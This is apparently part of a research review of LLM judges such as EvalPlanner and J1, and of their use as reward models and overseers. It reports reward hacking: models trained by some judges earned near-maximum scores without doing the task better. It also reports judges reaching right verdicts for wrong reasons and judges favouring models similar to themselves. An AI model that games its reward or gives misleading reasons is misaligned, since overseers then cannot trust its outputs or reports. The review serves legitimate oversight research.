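Self-Taught Evaluators used one general prompt for every task, with a fixed list of qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. But checking a proof requires different steps from assessing a story. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Saha, Li and colleagues trained a judge, EvalPlanner, to work out the steps for itself. Wang was the last of the five authors.

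EvalPlanner writes its judgment in three parts: a plan $z$, an execution $e$ that applies the plan to the answers, and a verdict $y$. For an instruction $x$ and answers $a$ and $b$, the probability of a verdict is

$$p(y \mid x,a,b) = \sum_{z}\sum_{e} p(y \mid e,z,x,a,b)\; p(e \mid z,x,a,b)\; p(z \mid x)$$

The last factor contains only $x$. When the team generated training data, the model wrote its plan before seeing either answer, so it could not tailor the criteria to favor one of them.

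In one example, a user supplies a description of a pub called The Phoenix and asks for its name and type. Answer A also lists the location and price range, while answer B gives only the two requested facts. The plan is to check for the requested facts, verify them against the description and look for anything extra. The execution finds the extra facts in A, and the verdict is B. The plan also contains a reference answer that calls the place a "French pub", so the execution faults both answers for writing just "pub". That criticism is doubtful, but it applies equally to both answers and doesn't affect the verdict. A training method that checks only verdicts would count all of this reasoning as correct.

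EvalPlanner learns from verdicts alone. Its training data included 17,588 synthetic pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators and 4,141 pairs of mathematics solutions, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong one. For each pair, the model wrote five plans and executed each plan eight times, four times with the two answers in each order. This produced 40 chains of reasoning, some ending in the right verdict and some in the wrong one.

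Self-Taught Evaluators threw the wrong chains away. Saha and colleagues used them as negative examples in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a chosen text more likely relative to a rejected one. If $c$ is a chain with the right verdict and $r$ is one with the wrong verdict, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)}\right)$$

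Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a chain, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen earlier copy assigns to it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. $\sigma$ is the same function as in the loss for ART's Truster.

Saha and colleagues describe this as training both the plans and their execution. But they define the pairs so that $c$ and $r$ contain the same plan, so the plan's probability appears in both fractions and cancels out. The loss therefore directly rewards better execution of a given plan, and any improvement in the plans must come indirectly or from an earlier stage, in which the model imitated chains with correct verdicts.

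EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, the best result at the time for a judge that writes out its reasoning. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 mathematics instructions, the seed model scored 84.0. Training it on verdicts without reasoning raised the score to 86.2, and training it to imitate correct reasoning chains raised it to 86.8. Adding DPO, which contrasts correct chains with incorrect ones, produced the largest gain and brought the score to 90.5. Letting the model design its own plans also helped. With imitation alone, it scored 86.8 when it planned freely and 83.9 when its plans were restricted to a list of criteria.

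The gain on RewardBench carried over unevenly to JudgeBench, which consists of difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Saha and colleagues scored models on it by position-consistent accuracy. The version of EvalPlanner that scored 93.9 on RewardBench got 50.9%, barely above its seed model's 50.3%. A version built on the newer Llama-3.3 improved more, from 48.6% to 56.6%. The Self-Taught Evaluator got 48.3%.

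### J1

EvalPlanner learned from batches of reasoning chains written in advance, while J1 uses reinforcement learning, with the current model producing new judgments at every step. Wang was second author on *J1*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt, as it can with the final answer to a mathematics problem. It can't check a poem or a piece of advice that way, but it can check a judge's verdict on a synthetic pair, even when the instruction asked for a poem, because the pair comes with a label. Whitehouse and colleagues could therefore use the same kind of reward to train one judge on 17,000 WildChat pairs and 5,000 mathematics pairs.

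The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of judgments for the same input and compares their rewards. A judgment with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and the algorithm makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely. If every judgment in a group earns the same reward, that group teaches the model nothing. The team used two rewards:

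- **Correctness:** 1 if the verdict matches the label, otherwise 0.
- **Consistency:** 1 only if the verdict matches the label in both orders of the answers, otherwise 0. Both orders go into the same training batch so that the program can compare them.

The judges are rewarded only for their verdicts, but they developed habits that would help a human marker too. In one example, two answers add up the elements of all 15 two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. The judge first solves the problem itself, reasoning that each number appears in five subsets, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. It then accepts the answer that reached 105 and finds the faulty addition in the other. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and GPT-4 ran into that limit when it graded Shepherd's critiques.

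Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Nobody had to supply correct scores, because the program has the judge score the two answers in each pair separately and gives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. This judge cannot have position bias, since it never receives two answers together, but it can give both the same score.

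The team measured both problems on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs in which one answer is objectively right. The pairwise judges reversed many verdicts when the order changed, and the single-answer judges tied on fewer pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy in one order | Position-consistent accuracy | Reversed verdicts or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B, pairs | 72.9% | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| J1-Llama-70B, single answers | – | 65.0% | 13.7% |
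| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, pairs | 76.8% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, single answers | – | 70.6% | 10.5% |

The last two rows describe one model trained to do both tasks. The two methods are closer in accuracy than the stricter measure suggests, though judging single answers scores higher on it. If a coin toss settled the 70B judge's ties, its single-answer accuracy would be about 65.0 + 13.7/2 = 71.9%, almost the same as its pairwise accuracy of 72.9% with the answers in one order. When the model is uncertain, single-answer judging mostly produces a tie, while pairwise judging still picks a winner, which may depend on the order of the answers.

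Averaging repeated scores can also break ties. When the 70B judge scored each answer 32 times and the team compared the averages, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%, but this took 32 times as much computation.

On RewardBench, J1 did not improve on EvalPlanner. The 70B judge scored 93.3 and the 32B judge 93.6, and these scores may be slightly inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose their final models. PPE Correctness is a better test of the new training method. J1-Llama-70B scored 72.9% on it, while EvalPlanner scored 70.2% with the same training data. The 32B judge scored 76.8%, up from its seed model's 66.5%. It also beat both OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on three of five benchmarks, though on JudgeBench it gained only 0.6 points over its seed model.

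### How the scores compare in 2026

Much smaller judges now match these RewardBench scores or come close. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) reported RewardBench scores of 91.3 for a judge with 14 billion parameters and 90.5 for a 70B Self-Taught Evaluator. The gap was wider on JudgeBench, where the smaller model scored 74.5% and the larger one 63.1%. They did not test J1, whose code and trained models were not public. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (October 2026) described two 7B judges that averaged about 91.5 on RewardBench's safety, mathematics and code pairs, but only 69.1 and 74.7 on the safety and mathematics parts of its successor, RewardBench 2.

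## AI judges as reward models and overseers

Benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a judge picks the right answer from pairs that researchers collected in advance. A reward model's task is harder, because the model it scores is learning to produce whatever scores highly. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics serve much the same purpose and have the same problems. Both are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This happened to CLIPScore when it was used to train a captioning model, and it may also happen to a judge with a high benchmark score.

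### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO, the algorithm used to train J1, can also train an ordinary chatbot if a reward model scores each of its answers. A judge that rates single answers provides these scores directly, while a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers.

One workaround is to compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability the judge assigns to the answer being better than the reference. Chenglong Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this probability often collapses when the judge reasons first, presumably because the reasoning already settled the verdict. The probability also measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from how much better the answer is. The team built two reward models from the same small Llama model and data. The one that wrote judgments was much better at ranking pairs, but most of its lead disappeared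 when its probabilities were used as rewards.

Their alternative is to count wins. If $o_1, \dots, o_m$ are the chatbot's answers to instruction $x$, the reward is

$$r(x, o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

where $o_i \succ o_j$ means that the judge prefers $o_i$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Verdicts can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each answer then has one win, and a group of equal rewards teaches GRPO nothing. The team therefore repeats comparisons, takes majority votes and looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. Rewards based on rankings raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions graded by a model, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

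However, comparing answers in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually. With eight answers, comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, while scoring each answer takes eight. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a scoring judge on the same hardware.

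Tianlu Wang's later papers on training chatbots use simpler rewards. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has twelve authors, including Wang, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Tianjian Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists Wang last. For open-ended instructions, both used scores from Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model that outputs a number without reasoning. For mathematics, both used Math-Verify, a program that checks final answers. Neither used Self-Taught Evaluators, EvalPlanner or J1. This may be partly because a reasoning judge can need at least as much computation as the model it trains.

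Both papers also show that results depend heavily on things other than the reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, using Athene's scores. The model won 53.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons when it wrote all its answers before training began, and 83.1% when it wrote new ones at every step. Tianjian Li and colleagues found that training the same Llama model on Athene's scores alone cut the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08. When they multiplied each answer's score by the share of the other answers that differed from it in meaning, the number rose to 5.49 and the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 48.7% to 55.2%.

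### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with questions in medicine and science. Each question had a list of weighted criteria, and an answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. In one format, the judge marked each criterion true or false. In the other, it rated each criterion from 0 to 10, the scale that J1 uses for single answers. The team trained two small Qwen models with each of two judges and tested them on four sets of questions, which gave 16 comparisons between the formats. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the final grading.

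Training on ratings produced a better model than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. This is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 23% of the time. The results for each judge are more informative. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons. Accuracy means agreement with the majority of three stronger models, and no human checked it. The gains with the larger judge were modest, at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

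Ties probably explain part of this. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, so GRPO had more differences to learn from, even if some ratings were slightly wrong.

The judge's accuracy still matters. Asking it to mark all the criteria at once made it less accurate in seven of eight settings, and marking them this way produced the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. But accurate marking may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that even strong graders using a list of criteria can favour answers that other judges, without the list, rate worse overall.

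The experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale shows even more clearly that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold standard" and trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then used these judges to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold standard | Trained models' final scores from gold standard |
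|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | High |

The third and fourth judges agree with the gold standard almost equally often, but training with them gives opposite results. The models that got low scores from the gold standard got nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train them. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. The high scores were also misleading, because the models that got them had learned to write outputs that the gold standard scored too highly. The study therefore shows that a judge's agreement with the gold standard on fixed examples does not predict the outcome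 of training with that judge, but it does not show that reasoning judges produce better chatbots.

These findings are relevant to J1, which was also trained only with reinforcement learning, though with different labels and larger models. Liu and colleagues list J1 among the reasoning judges that researchers had tested on fixed benchmarks but had not systematically tested in training other models.

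### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Self-Taught Evaluators and J1 both check only the verdict. Su and colleagues point out that a reward based on the verdict alone applies equally to every step of a critique, so it cannot distinguish a sound critique from a flawed one that reaches the same verdict.

Models are especially likely to reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning when they compare two answers, because a guess is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared this task with mathematics and found that models seldom reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but often picked the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique.

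Binghai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often a judge's reasons match those of human experts. They started from expert explanations of why one answer was better and used GPT-5 to split each into separate points. A judge then listed five reasons for its own verdict, and another model matched them to the experts' points. No reason could count twice. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is

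$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

where $|R_k|$ is the number of expert points for example $k$, and $S_k$ is the total score of the best matching, with up to one point for each match.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The experts preferred answer B, partly because A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it praised B's emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. o3-mini matched none of the experts' four points, while the larger o3 matched three.

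Across 19 models, the best rationale consistency scores were only around 0.4. A judge can notice a real fault that the expert left out, so this doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons were wrong. The comparison between models is more informative. O3-mini picked the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The team calls this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that hides its aims during training, and nothing in the experiment suggests such an intention.

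Training a Qwen3 judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. The team then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, so the judge had to get both right. Rationale consistency rose to 37.2%.

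The judge trained this way was also a better reward model. A chatbot trained with it scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark, against 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The new judge's verdicts were also more accurate (82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench), so the gain may not come from better reasons alone.

This remedy needs human explanations, and so requires the labelling work that Self-Taught Evaluators avoids. Synthetic pairs could partly replace those explanations. The altered instruction shows what changed, so a second model could check whether the judge's reasons mention that difference. Self-Taught Evaluators did not use this information, and the check would still miss faults that the altered instruction did not introduce.

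### Judges that share tastes and errors with other models

Many developers train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, then have a related model judge the result. *Preference Leakage* (Dawei Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges favour their own students, meaning the models trained on their answers. This leakage is unrelated to the gender leakage in Tianlu Wang's bias research. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate students on each model's answers, then had all three models judge the students against each other.

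The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favor their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's excess is (60 − 50)/50 = 20%. The score is the average of this excess and Gemini's excess for its own student.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is therefore common but not universal. It also weakened as the relation between the judge and the author of the training data became more distant:

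| Relation between judge and author of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that judges respond to familiar style without recognising its source. The score was only 5.2% when the students learned from a model's preferences between answers instead of copying its answers. Leakage is therefore less of a concern, though still present, when a judge serves only as a reward model.

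Models can also resemble each other without such a link. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance.

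Nine judges marked free-text answers from other models as right or wrong without an answer key. The team estimated the models' true ability from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. These correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

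In a further comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a panel of strong judges will be less reliable than expected for its size, because its members may all miss the same error. Self-Taught Evaluators may have both problems, since it started from Llama and learned partly from text generated by Mixtral, but neither study tested it.

### Synthetic judges and scalable oversight

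Scalable oversight methods, which often use other AI systems, help people supervise AI whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. There is a clear case for using the judges this way, although Wang's papers do not present them as a solution to this problem. Synthetic pairs cost far less than expert labels, and developers can produce new ones whenever models improve. The judges also write out their reasoning for people to inspect, although the results on rationale consistency limit how much people can conclude from it.

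The main doubt concerns the labels. The label on a synthetic pair is reliable because one response was deliberately generated to answer the wrong question. An overseer has to compare two serious attempts, with no planted error, by a model that may be more capable than the overseer. Success on synthetic pairs does not show that a judge can do this.

Self-Taught Evaluators and J1 also favour pairs that the judge can already handle. With either method, the judge learns nothing from a pair it always gets wrong. Training can therefore make it more reliable on pairs it sometimes gets right, but the hardest pairs contribute little or nothing.

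Some evidence suggests that a weaker model can still help train a stronger one. Goel and colleagues had small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters label training data for models of 7 to 9 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Training on true labels brought them to 86.3%. The larger models gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes, so the growing similarity between models could weaken this kind of training as well.

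This result only partly supports using weak models as judges. The small models labelled examples rather than comparing answers. They had also trained on the correct labels for each task, so they were more accurate than their students at the start. An overseer of superhuman work would not have those labels.

Specialised training can also make a small judge better than a large one in a narrow field. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but its accuracy from Chinese into English was only 59%, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

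The best reply to the doubt about synthetic labels is that a program can check the answers to some tasks. The mathematics pairs used to train EvalPlanner and J1 get their labels from an answer key, so a label can be correct even when the judge cannot solve the problem, and the wrong solution can be a genuine failed attempt.

Such labels cover only some tasks, even within mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues removed problems that asked for a proof, because matching final answers cannot check a proof. It is still unclear whether skill learned on checkable problems carries over to advice, policy or research plans. One discouraging sign is that Dawei Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematics and more on subjective tasks such as writing. This suggests that judges are most susceptible to shared tastes on tasks where their verdicts can't be checked against an answer key.

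### Social bias in the seed model

Self-Taught Evaluators has no training step specifically for removing the seed model's social biases. A judge can learn to spot an answer to the wrong instruction and still prefer, for example, a stereotyped story to an equally good one without the stereotype. According to the impact statement in the EvalPlanner paper, that method's synthetic data can also reflect stereotypes in the seed model.

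No one appears to have published a test of demographic bias in Self-Taught Evaluators, EvalPlanner or J1. Their reported results cover accuracy and position bias, neither of which would reveal demographic bias. The closest recent measurement, by Abdel Magid and colleagues, covers reward models for images, not judges of text.

### How one laboratory checks its graders

The study of rationale consistency, which comes mainly from Alibaba's Qwen team, shows how an AI laboratory uses and checks model graders. Binghai Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the experts' explanations into points, one Qwen model to match reasons during evaluation, and a smaller one to supply rewards during training. They used DeepSeek-R1 to classify the faults in the judges' reasoning.

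They inspected 93 of GPT-5's results by hand and found them faithful to the experts' explanations. To check the matching, they repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, and the two graders' scores were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.983$). They also collected a second set of creative writing examples from different annotators and dropped any on which the annotators disagreed. The models ranked similarly on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.85.

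Repeating the grading with DeepSeek-R1 shows that the scores do not depend on one grader's quirks, but two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Humans inspected only how the explanations were split, so the matching received less direct human checking. The team concluded that human annotation will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.
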